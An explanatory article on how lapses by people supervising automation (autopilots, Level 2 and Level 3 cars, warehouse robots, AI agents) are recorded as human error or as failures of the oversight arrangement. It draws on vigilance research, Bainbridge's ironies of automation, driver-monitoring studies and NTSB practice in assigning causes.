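# How failures of human supervisors of automation are recorded: human error or oversight failure

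## What it means to supervise automation, and two ways to record a failure

Many automated machines are supervised by a person who has to notice when the machine goes wrong and step in. Airline pilots watch autopilots, drivers watch cars that steer themselves, and people who use AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) approve or stop what the agent does next. Sometimes the machine fails and the supervisor acts too late or not at all. A crash investigator, police officer, court or incident database editor then has to record what happened. They can record an error by the supervisor, or a failure of the whole arrangement that should have caught the machine's fault, of which the supervisor was one part. Regulators and researchers work from these records, so the choice affects what they count and what they try to fix.

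### The supervisor's job

Engineers call this way of working supervisory control, and the usual account of it comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a simple human-machine system, a person reads displays and moves controls, and the machine responds. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, placed a computer between the person and the machine. The computer runs a fast inner loop, measuring and correcting without human input. The person runs a slower outer loop, giving the computer goals and reading its reports. For example, an autopilot holds an altitude by making constant small adjustments, while the pilot picks the altitude and checks that the aircraft keeps to it. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe the human role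 as "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes in systems that are otherwise automatically controlled".

*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces a version of Sheridan's list that gives the supervisor five jobs: plan the task, instruct the computer, monitor what it does, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience. The 1984 list has a sixth, between monitoring and intervening, which is discovering that the machine has failed or finished. Sheridan's *Automation*, a short undated statement, calls the corresponding step diagnosing. It is useful to separate discovery from monitoring because a person can watch a display for an hour without discovering the fault it shows.

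Few real supervisors do all of this. A driver who switches on a lane-centring system chooses when to start it and at what speed, but the manufacturer did the planning and most of the instructing years before. The people who made those earlier decisions are not present when the system fails. The driver's remaining job is to monitor the system and intervene. This is "supervisory control" in the looser sense, in which a machine does the task and a person watches it and steps in when needed.

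Supervisors also differ in what happens if they do nothing. Tsamados and colleagues reprint an old ten-step scale by Sheridan and a co-author, Verplank. At one step the computer acts only if the human approves. At the next it tells the human what it is about to do, in time for the human to stop it. An absent supervisor brings the first machine to a halt and makes no difference at all to the second. (An approver who clicks "yes" without reading has turned the first into something very like the second.)

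### Driving: Level 2, Level 3 and test vehicles

The engineering society SAE International maintains a standard vocabulary for automation in cars. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, by who does which part of the driving. Only two of the levels matter much for supervision.

At Level 2, or partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, spots hazards and responds to them. The system can detect some objects and events but not all, so the driver has to cover known gaps as well as breakdowns. The driver must supervise the whole time, even when the manufacturer allows hands off the wheel.

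At Level 3 the system does all of the driving under the conditions its designers chose, such as slow traffic on a motorway. Unlike a Level 2 driver, who has to watch for problems, the person in the driver's seat need not supervise, but must be ready to take over when the system signals them to or when something plainly breaks. SAE International calls this readiness receptivity and gives the example of a fire alarm, which a person can notice without having monitored it.

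SAE International assigns levels of automation by what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do, so a prototype meant for Level 4 (no human backup) stays Level 4 even with a test driver on board. This confuses people because the test driver, an employee of the developer, watches the road and brakes if the software errs, which looks like Level 2. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was a test vehicle with an operator in the seat. *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (SAE International, 2020), a separate document for prototypes at Levels 3 to 5, covers the training of "in-vehicle fallback test drivers". The revision drew on an industry consortium's procedures for selecting, training and overseeing them (SAE International, 2020). Unlike a customer, a test driver has an employer who sets the hours and the route and can check whether the driver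 is watching the road.

The SAE levels define a person's role by what the design expects, regardless of what the person actually does. A driver who ignores the road is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the designated fallback. An investigator recording a failure can therefore tell from the level who had the duty to watch, but not whether an ordinary person could have carried it out. SAE International also presents its levels as technical descriptions, not legal ones.

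### What a successful intervention needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The person must have causal power, meaning that some available action would make a real difference. They must also have epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the situation. They need self-control, which includes the ability to keep paying attention. Finally, they need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job.

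Their account covers every kind of oversight, including that of software that ranks university applicants, where nobody has to act within seconds. Around a moving machine, time deserves a place of its own; Sterz and colleagues themselves note that time pressure can undermine both knowledge and power. For a willing supervisor of such a machine, then, preventing harm takes the following:

1. The supervisor can perceive the fault, directly or through an alert.
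2. The supervisor is attending when the sign appears.
3. Enough time remains to understand it, decide and act.
4. The control works, so that pressing the brake or the stop button does stop the machine.

If any one of these fails, so does the intervention. Designers and employers largely settle the first, third and fourth before the shift begins, and they also influence the second. Sterz and colleagues imagine a job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, so dull that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander, and conclude that such oversight becomes ineffective. Decades of experiments on monitoring give that worry some support.

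Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so a supervisor who lacked any one of them was neither effective nor to blame. Taken literally, this goes too far, since it would also excuse someone who turned up drunk and so had no self-control at the crucial moment. Most people would answer that the person had control earlier, when choosing to drink. Sterz and colleagues also warn against applying their definition in law. Still, the link between power and blame seems to match how supervisors feel. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash, than participants who had such a choice.

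### One missed intervention, two records

In a hypothetical warehouse, Dana monitors eight driverless forklifts on a wall of screens. One of them has run for eleven weeks without a fault. One night its vision system misclassifies a pallet wrapped in clear plastic film as empty floor. The forklift drives on, and the load topples and breaks a worker's ankle. The first visible sign of trouble, the forklift's failure to slow down, comes four seconds before the impact. The stop button works, but no alarm sounds and Dana is reading a text message.

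Two accurate records of the same incident can lead to different fixes. A shift manager who writes "operator inattentive" will warn Dana, retrain her, ban phones or hire somebody else. A safety engineer may instead write "oversight arrangement failed", because one person had eight screens, no alarm and four seconds to react. Starting from that record, the engineer will add an alarm, give each supervisor fewer machines, or halve the forklift's speed near pallets to allow eight seconds.

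The choice of remedy depends on whether an attentive Dana would have stopped the forklift, which neither phrase records. If she would probably have been looking at one of the other seven screens, reading the text message made little difference, and her replacement will do no better. If the forklift's failure to slow was obvious on screen and four seconds was ample time to stop it, the message mattered a great deal. Even then, the employer might ask why someone in that job had started reading messages in the twelfth week of nothing happening.

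### Human error

"Inattentive" is a crude description. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* gives the psychologist James Reason's definition of error as "the failure of planned actions to achieve their desired goal". Safety specialists in many fields use Reason's distinctions between types of failure. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains these types to employers, with a different remedy for each.

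A slip is an action that does not go as planned, such as pressing the wrong button. A lapse is a forgotten step. Both happen in familiar work that needs little concentration, and HSE advises that training cannot eliminate them, though better design can make them rarer. A mistake is doing the wrong thing while believing it to be right, and training does help with mistakes. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually well meant and often a shortcut around a badly designed task. The remedies are to make the rule workable, explain the reason for it and improve the chances of detecting breaches.

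Dana's failure to stop the forklift could fit any of these categories. She may have reached for the stop button and pressed the one for the next forklift (a slip), or meant to look back at the wall after one glance at her phone and forgotten (a lapse). She may have seen the forklift and assumed it would brake, as it had for eleven weeks (a mistake). If the warehouse banned phones, reading the message was a violation. In each case, an outsider would see only that nobody stopped the forklift. HSE acknowledges that an error can be difficult to place in a single category, and advises investigators to find out why the individual failed rather than stop at "operator error".

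HSE uses "error" only for unintended types of human failure. In an incident record, "human error" is a broader label for any act or omission by a person, intended or not, that is given as the cause of the event.

Reason also described two attitudes investigators take to such events, and *It is time to talk about people* sets them out for health care. The person approach blames the individual closest to the harm. The system approach assumes people are fallible and examines everything that contributed, including weaknesses that were in the system long before anyone did anything unsafe. The decision to give one person eight screens, for example, was perhaps a year old, while Dana's message was minutes old at most. The limit of the system approach is that investigators can trace contributing factors outward until nobody in particular has to change anything. HSE takes a middle position, that managing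 the performance of front-line staff has "obvious merit" provided managers also consider the context in which those people work.

### Oversight failure

An oversight failure is a failure of the whole arrangement that should catch the machine's faults: the person, the design of the task, the alerts, the time available and the organisation's checks. In research on human control of autonomous systems, *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* draws a similar boundary. It treats the technology and its user as one system of joint control, with a remote supervisor, if there is one, as a third agent.

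An oversight failure is different from a fault in the machine, though the two are easily confused. When the forklift's camera misread the pallet, that was a technical failure; the oversight failure was that no person or safeguard then stopped the forklift. A database could record the camera fault in detail and omit the oversight failure. Calling something an oversight failure also does not mean the supervisor was blameless, since the supervisor is part of the oversight arrangement and sometimes the part that failed. Because every harm that a supervised machine causes is in some sense a harm that oversight did not prevent, the label adds almost nothing unless the record also specifies which part failed.

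Both descriptions can be true of one event, and official investigators use both. In February 2024, a Ford in hands-free Level 2 mode struck a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing that car's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the Ford driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) also lists the system's inability to detect the stationary car as a contributing factor, and criticises a driver-monitoring camera whose distraction timer restarted after a brief glance at the road.

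### Incident codes

A narrative report can include both descriptions, but a database often cannot, because its users rely on incident codes to count and retrieve thousands of events. These codes are fixed labels that an editor or analyst attaches to each event. One code could be "operator inattentive" and another "oversight arrangement failed."

Single-label coding gives each event exactly one label. This suits categories that are mutually exclusive by definition, such as the SAE levels, because a driving feature cannot be both Level 3 and Level 4. But an event can have more than one cause, so someone has to decide which to record. Suppose that, in 100 events, the supervisor was inattentive in 70, the arrangement was defective in 60, and both were true in 40.

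| Coding rule | Operator inattentive | Oversight arrangement failed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, person takes priority | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| One label, arrangement takes priority | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Both labels allowed | 70 | 60 | 10 |

All three rows cover the same events. A reader who sees only the first row will conclude that inattention is more than three times as common as bad arrangements, and one who sees only the second will conclude that it is half as common. Only multi-label coding, in the last row, recovers the example's original numbers.

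Hospitals already work this way. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* used Reason's categories and found that some errors fitted more than one type of unsafe act, and that most had several conditions behind them. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy* applies to cancer treatment, has one tier for the person's act and another for the conditions behind it, including problems in the human-computer interface or the automation. An analyst can fill in both. The totals then no longer add up to the number of events, which makes them awkward to chart, and an analyst in a hurry can tick every box. The ticks also don't show which factor mattered most, so anyone who wants a ranking has to ask for it separately.

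## Why people miss failures of automation they are watching

An editor who files an event under "operator inattentive" does not explain why the operator was inattentive. Psychologists have studied that question since the 1940s and have found several ways a person assigned to watch a machine can miss its failure. In some of them, the person is looking straight at the problem.

### The vigilance decrement

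During the Second World War, radar observers in British patrol aircraft watched their screens on long flights for the blip of a German submarine. They had extensive training and strong reasons to care, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, which the psychologist Norman Mackworth carried out. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, treats his experiments as the start of systematic research on sustained attention.

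In Mackworth's test, participants watched a single pointer, like a clock hand, on a plain white surface. The pointer moved the same distance every second but occasionally skipped a step, and their only job was to report the skips. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one movement in a hundred. Some participants did this for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break.

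During the two-hour watch, detection fell after the first half hour and stayed low. Shalev calls the fall drastic, while the National Research Council chapter puts it at about 10 percent, followed by a slower decline. This decline in detecting rare signals during a watch is called the vigilance decrement, and later experiments have reproduced it many times. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

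A half-hour break restored performance completely. In another version of the test, participants were also waiting for a telephone message. It came after an hour and urged them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. Warning people to expect more signals while an aircraft crossed a supposed danger zone had no effect.

Someone who reports fewer signals has not necessarily become worse at seeing them. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people decide whether a faint signal is present, separates two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the observer can tell signals from non-signals:

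d′ = (average impression from signals − average impression from non-signals) ÷ standard deviation

The criterion is how strong an impression has to be before the observer reports it. A third possibility is that the observer has stopped looking some of the time. The table below shows all three for an imaginary observer who starts with a d′ of 2.

| Change during the watch | Signals reported | False alarms |
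|---|---|---|
| None (start of watch) | 84% | 16% |
| Stricter criterion, by half a standard deviation | 69% | 7% |
| Sensitivity falls from 2 to 1 | 50% | 16% |
| Observer looks away a fifth of the time | 67% | 13% |

Since 1963, researchers have disagreed about which row of the table describes real observers. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this work, recounts that Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion that year, while Mackworth and Taylor found lower sensitivity. Mackworth and Taylor's participants responded every five seconds, whereas Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less. Some researchers concluded that slow tasks shift the criterion and fast ones reduce sensitivity. The review reports recent challenges to the sensitivity explanation, partly because observers in many of the studies raised few false alarms. It also points out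 that lapses of attention can produce totals that look like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. For the last row of the table, the usual formulas would give a d′ of about 1.6, although the observer's eyesight and judgment never changed.

A camera can detect when a supervisor looks away, but not when a supervisor sees an unclear shape and waits to be more certain.

The clock test also differs from most supervisory jobs. It was duller than driving, so it probably exaggerates the problem. Some experiments with complicated displays, in which any of 6 to 36 sources could produce a signal, found that detection declined little or not at all over several hours, though observers still missed signals throughout. On the other hand, people detect signals better when they are frequent, and the clock skipped 36 times an hour, while a partly automated car may go months without making a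 dangerous mistake.

### Machines that are reliable in the same way every time

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave participants an automated detector, which Mackworth's participants did not have. Their 40 participants worked at a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They manually kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel, while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

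*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with the same layout and 24 participants. Four meters had moving pointers, and 16 times in every ten minutes one pointer drifted off centre. Normally an automated routine detected the drift, lit a red lamp and corrected it. When the routine failed, a green "OK" lamp stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drift and press a key. In one group the routine's reliability stayed constant, and it caught 14 of the 16 drifts in every ten minutes for half the participants and 9 of 16 for the other half. In the other group its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

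The groups started out about equal, but after the fourth block the people with variable automation were catching more than 80 percent of the failures, while those with constant automation were still catching few. For the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the routine off. The constant group improved but never caught up. The 1993 paper reports the same pattern, with a substantial gap after about 20 minutes.

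The researchers were surprised that, within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the routine caught 88 percent of malfunctions or only 56 percent. The damage seemed to come from the reliability staying constant. Their explanation was that people form a fixed opinion of a device early on and stop revising it if the device's behavior doesn't change. With 24 people divided among the conditions, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the reliability level.

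Workload also mattered. When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh removed the joystick and fuel tasks, leaving people only to monitor, detection was very efficient regardless of the automation's reliability. This seems to conflict with Mackworth's results, since his participants also had a single task and still got worse at it. But the two tasks differed in several ways, including how long a signal lasted. Mackworth's pointer skips were over at once, whereas a drifting meter stayed visible for ten seconds. A supervisor's other work competes with monitoring, and reliable automation makes monitoring the easiest task to neglect.

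### Losing the picture, and the time it takes to get it back

A person can notice that something is wrong and still be unable to deal with it in time. Someone steering a car by hand knows where the other cars are and what they will probably do next, because steering depends on it. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, trace the link between automation and the loss of situation awareness to Endsley and Kiris, who in 1995 had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system. When the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the shift from solving the problem to watching a machine solve it, and found that giving people more control over the task reduced the loss.

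Handing control back to people does not always hurt their performance. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people alternated between ten minutes of manual work and ten minutes with one task automated, and they did not get measurably worse at that task when they took it back. Ten minutes may be too short for people to lose track of what is happening in the task.

For cars, most of the evidence concerns takeover time, the delay between a request to take control and the driver taking it. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. According to its published summary, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when they were alerted by sound or vibration rather than by a visual alert or not at all. They took longer when they were holding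 a phone or other device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

Urgency makes all these numbers harder to interpret. A driver who takes eight seconds to take over when nothing is pressing may be able to do it in two, so a long average can reflect a lack of hurry. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

Takeover times vary too much for a single figure to represent them. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 cases in which study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. In 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. If a designer allows only the average time, many drivers will not have taken control before it runs out. Zhang and colleagues found that the conditions with the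 longest average times also had the widest spread.

Some cars allow far less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real vehicles at the limits of what their steering systems could handle. The alerts to take over came about half a second before the car left the lane (0.56 seconds on average for one vehicle and 0.47 for the other). A driver who relied on the alert would have had about a fifth of the 2.72-second average.

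Most takeover experiments also alert the driver, which makes them a better guide to Level 3 than to Level 2, where drivers often have to notice the danger unprompted. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* studied that case in a simulator. Most drivers acted on hazards early when driving manually, but when the car was steering itself, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and with less time left before a collision.

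### Eyes on the obstacle

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether keeping drivers' eyes on the road stops them from missing failures of the automation. At a track in Sweden, 106 drivers, all Volvo employees, used a car that followed another car almost perfectly for half an hour.

The first 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise and no reminders. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the test car approached a stationary inflatable car. The test car braked by itself for this group.

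For the other 76 drivers, it did not. They had read a manual on the system's limits or attended a class about them, and a warning appeared if they looked away too long. The obstacle was either the inflatable car or a full garbage bag. It came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the lead car, and reappeared when the lead car swerved about three seconds before the driver would reach it. Twenty-one of the 76, or 28 percent, hit the obstacle while looking at it.

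The researchers reported glances in detail for a group of 16 drivers, which included five of those 21. All five looked at the road ahead throughout the last five seconds. One had been about to steer, but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the obstacle but does not realise that the car will not avoid it.

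Pipkorn and colleagues reanalysed recordings of the same 76 drivers to see whether holding the wheel had helped. The 30 who had been required to hold it responded no earlier than the rest. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car. However, the researchers asked about trust after the event, when drivers who had just hit a garbage bag had a reason to say they had trusted the car, so the ratings cannot show how much of the delay trust caused.

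The experiment has other limitations. A safety driver sat in the back seat, and two of the five drivers described above said they had decided not to intervene. Some remarked that a controlled test was probably not dangerous. Nobody drove the same course manually, so the experiment gives no crash rate for drivers without automation. It does show that a driver can keep their eyes forward and hands on the wheel, the usual outward tests of attention, and still fail to act.

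### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the best-known paper on the subject, describes several of these mechanisms together. It came out a decade before the flight-simulator experiments and is mainly about chemical plants and other process industries. In the paper, an irony is a result directly opposite to the one expected.

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate. The operator gets what is left, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.
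2. Skills fade without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner, overshooting and correcting.
3. Takeovers come when something is already wrong, so they call for more skill than ordinary operation does.
4. Good decisions depend on knowing the current state of the process, and that knowledge takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no such period.
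5. People cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm has to do it for them, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.
6. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, so the operator cannot check its decisions as fast as it makes them. At most, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

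Bainbridge concludes that automation leaves people with a task that only someone actively controlling the process could do. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the most spending on training their operators.

The fifth premise is the weakest as stated. Bainbridge cites Mackworth for the claim that sustained monitoring is "humanly impossible", but Mackworth's participants kept monitoring, though they got worse at it. A fall in performance of about 10 percent is a good reason to install an alarm, but it does not show that an operator who missed something could not have seen it.

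Whether the second premise holds depends on who the operators are. In 1983 many of them had once run their plants by hand, and Bainbridge worried that automated systems relied on skills the next generation would never acquire. Drivers today still mostly learn without automation and do much of their driving themselves, so the fourth premise probably matters more for them than the second.

The sixth premise also fits some supervisors better than others. A plant operator may have no independent way of knowing the right setting for a valve, whereas a driver can see a lorry across the road. The premise is a better fit for people who approve the work of AI agents, because an agent may produce work far faster than its user can check it.

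Bainbridge proposed several remedies. Where shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the machine should shut itself down. Otherwise, operators might control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. A driver with three seconds to avoid a garbage bag faces a failure that develops this quickly.

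### Fewer faults and the same number of misses

Bainbridge's paper has no equations, but the central worry is easy to put in numbers. The harm that gets past a supervisor depends on how often the machine fails and on how often the supervisor catches it:

misses = faults × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a machine has 100 faults a year and its supervisor catches 95 percent of them, so five get through. Engineers then improve the machine until it has only 10 faults a year. The supervisor, with so little to do, now catches only half of them, and five still get through. The table adds two other possible outcomes. All the numbers are invented.

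| Machine and supervisor | Faults | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine, alert supervisor | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| Improved machine, supervisor much less alert | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Improved machine, supervisor slightly less alert | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Nearly faultless machine, supervisor asleep | 4 | 0% | 4 |

Improving the machine reduces the number of missed faults only if the share that supervisors miss grows by a smaller factor than the number of faults shrinks. This is harder to achieve when supervisors are very alert, because a small drop in the share they catch can greatly increase the share they miss. If they go from catching 95 percent of faults to catching 90 percent, the share they miss doubles, which cancels out a halving of the faults. Supervisors who catch only 60 percent would have to drop to 20 percent before the share they miss doubled.

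This effect has a limit, because a supervisor can at worst miss every fault. Once the machine has fewer than five faults a year, it does better than the original pair of machine and supervisor, even if the supervisor catches nothing. The worrying stage comes before that, when the machine is reliable enough that people pay less attention but still needs them to catch its faults.

The experiments don't show how fast detection falls in real use, so that would have to be measured. Vigilance research suggests that rarer signals are harder to catch. Yet in the 1992 experiment, people whose automation missed seven malfunctions per ten-minute block caught no larger a share of them than people whose automation missed two. Even two misses every ten minutes is far more than a car buyer would accept. The formula also leaves out severity, and it counts total faults, which can rise even as a car improves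 if its owner uses the system on more roads.

In the first two rows the same number of faults gets through, but the second supervisor misses half of all faults and looks negligent. A database that recorded only "operator failed to respond" would contain five entries in either year and would not show that the job had changed.

### What driver monitoring can and cannot do

Carmakers have mostly responded with driver monitoring systems, which measure attention using the steering wheel or a camera aimed at the driver's face. Warnings typically escalate if the driver ignores them. Pipkorn and colleagues note that European rules at the time required a visual warning after 15 seconds of driving with hands off the wheel, and an added sound after 30 seconds.

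Such reminders do change where people look. In the Swedish study, one version displayed a message when the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds in a single glance. After seven seconds, it repeated the message with a red icon and gently slowed the car. None of the 16 drivers with this version looked away for more than eight seconds, compared with 11 of the 30 who had no reminders. The 16 had also received fuller instructions, so the difference can't be attributed to the reminders alone. A researcher in the back seat detected the glances by watching live video of the driver's face, and was presumably harder to fool than a commercial sensor.

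Five of those 16 drivers still hit the garbage bag. The reminders had corrected where they looked without changing what they expected the car to do. A monitoring system can also fail at the easier task of measuring gaze, as in the Ford whose distraction timer restarted after a brief glance at the road.

Another weakness of steering-wheel sensors is that they measure force on the wheel, which is only an indirect sign of attention. One driver quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, when distracted by music or a phone call, would forget to nudge the wheel until the car beeped and switched its automation off. Another had trouble proving that his or her hands were on the wheel without accidentally disengaging the system. The lockout in the first case stops an inattentive person from supervising the automation, but it also immediately hands the driving to someone who was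 not paying attention.

An attention reminder reacts to the driver, so it can work even when the car has not detected a problem, whereas a takeover request depends on the car detecting a problem on the road or a fault. Sound and vibration speed up the response to a takeover request, as Zhang and colleagues found, but these signals cannot help if the car has not recognised the obstacle. In the Swedish test, the car gave no warning about the bag.

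Monitoring may be more useful for identifying drivers at risk than for correcting them in the moment. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a further analysis of the Swedish drives, which found that people who responded slowly to reminders during the half hour were more likely to crash at the end of it. Two other signs were little attention to the road ahead, present in 70 percent of those who crashed, and an unusually fixed stare at the centre of the road, which a simple camera system would score as excellent attention. A manufacturer could use such signs to withdraw the automation before an emergency.

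De Winter and co-workers at Delft University of Technology make a more radical proposal, which reverses the roles. They think people are probably not suited to supervising today's driving automation, so they would have the human drive and an eye-tracking system hand control to the computer only when the driver is distracted. They suggest not telling drivers about the backup, so that they do not come to rely on it. But drivers might soon discover it, since the car would steer itself whenever they looked at a phone.

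### The dispute over "complacency"

Researchers often use the term "automation complacency" for reduced monitoring of a reliable machine. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects pilots' and controllers' accounts of incidents, used "complacency" as an incident code before anyone had measured its effects. The coding manual defined it as a self-satisfaction that may lead to non-vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". According to the 1992 report, which describes this code, the term was still poorly defined.

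In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticised the concept of complacency as a folk model, an everyday notion presented as a scientific explanation. They argued that it relabels behaviour without explaining how the behaviour comes about. For example, an investigator may say that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency, then cite the missed warning as proof of the complacency. Because this reasoning is circular, no evidence could count against it.

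Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 by pointing to operational measures, which an experimenter can record without guessing at anyone's state of mind. Examples include detection rates and how often a person looks at the automated display compared with when the same person does the task by hand.

The reply works well for the laboratory. In the flight-simulator experiments, the researchers predicted that constant reliability would reduce detection, and the results could have proved them wrong, so the reasoning was not circular. But the experiments varied the automation's reliability and measured missed failures without measuring self-satisfaction. The participants in the 1992 study were also told to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks. Someone who then looked at the meters less often was following instructions, and "complacent" seems an odd word for that.

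In accident investigations, Dekker and Hollnagel's position is the stronger one. An investigator rarely has a baseline for the person involved, and when the only evidence is a missed alarm, "complacency" judges the person's character without adding information. A measured fact, such as "eyes off the road for five of the last six seconds", is more useful. It also avoids wrongly describing cases like the Swedish crashes as "reduced monitoring", since the drivers in those crashes were looking at the obstacle.

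Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, have since extended the criticism to their field's standard remedies, which they list as training, procedures, design and automation. Following Bainbridge, they call a solution that makes its problem worse an "irony". For example, a company that responds to every missed alarm by adding another may cause more alarms to be missed.

### From a group result to one person's lapse

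None of these experiments found that everyone fails. For example, 55 of the 76 Swedish drivers avoided the obstacle. In *Highly automated driving*, a study of takeovers at Level 3, working memory was the main predictor of who avoided a collision, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Greater inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response, was associated with a higher risk of collision, perhaps because people who were better at holding back were also slower to grab the wheel.

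An investigator has to judge a single event, but an experiment only gives a rate for a group. Suppose a driver reading a message hits an obstacle like the one on the Swedish track. The measured crash rate among drivers who had reminders to watch the road was 28 percent. Suppose the rate among drivers who are reading is 56 percent, a made-up figure. If everyone who would crash while watching would also crash while reading, half of the readers' crashes would have happened even if the drivers had been watching.

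The investigator cannot tell from the percentages which half this driver belongs to, but might be able to tell from evidence in the car of when the obstacle first became visible, whether an alert sounded, how quickly the driver had reacted to earlier alerts, and how many seconds were left when the driver looked up.

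## How investigators choose which cause to name

Even an investigator with all that evidence has to choose which causes to name. Suppose the data show that the driver would have braked in time if they had been watching the road. The driver's inattention was then necessary for the crash, but so were the car's failure to recognise the obstacle, the lack of an alert, and the garbage bag somebody had dropped on the road. The investigator has to reduce this list to an official finding of a sentence or two, which is all that most readers will read.

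### Probable cause and contributing factors

In its form for companies that take part in investigations, the US NTSB describes itself as an independent agency that Congress has charged with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other modes, including roads, railways and pipelines. It must determine the probable cause of each accident and, where appropriate, recommend safety measures. It cannot fine anyone or order a recall, so it relies on persuading others to adopt its recommendations.

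The NTSB distinguishes the probable cause of an accident from contributing factors. The probable cause is what it considers the main explanation, and can include more than one thing. A contributing factor also helped bring about the accident, but the NTSB considers it secondary.

A minor airport accident shows how investigators rank causes. A tug driver was pushing a regional jet backwards while a colleague, the wing walker, watched for obstacles. The wing walker signalled to stop, but the driver kept pushing, and the jet's tail struck the tail of another. The NTSB named the pair's lack of communication and the driver's failure to monitor the wing walker properly as the probable cause. It named lightning near the airport, which was why the crew were not wearing headsets, as the contributing factor. With a headset, the wing walker could presumably have told the driver to stop. The lightning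 may therefore have been as necessary to the collision as the driver's inattention, but it came earlier and nobody could have prevented it.

*Death By Uber 4*, Green's critique of the NTSB's finding in the Tempe case, traces the ranking of causes to Jerome Lederer, an early American air-safety official. Lederer treated the "proximate" cause as the probable cause and more remote causes as contributing factors. In everyday English, "proximate" suggests closeness in time, but the legal dictionary Green quotes also gives the meaning of closeness "in causal relation". In that sense, the proximate cause could be a decision made months earlier.

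Neither rank is supposed to assign blame. Under *Nature of investigation*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, NTSB investigations are fact-finding proceedings that are not meant to determine "the rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity". A separate statute keeps NTSB reports out of evidence in civil suits for damages. But a finding that begins with a person's "failure to monitor" sounds much like blame, and newspapers can interpret it that way.

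In practice, investigators have usually named the person nearest the accident as the main cause. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, says the NTSB's past findings often focused narrowly on the acts just before an accident and listed institutional failures as contributing factors. Green cites Holden's 2009 analysis of 27 accidents, in which the NTSB had named a human as the cause of 26. Aerossurance's *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples (and the Bad Apple Index)* gave eight reports a combined score of 5.5 out of 8 for blaming crews. These are small samples of mostly ordinary accidents, and some of those crews may well have been the main problem.

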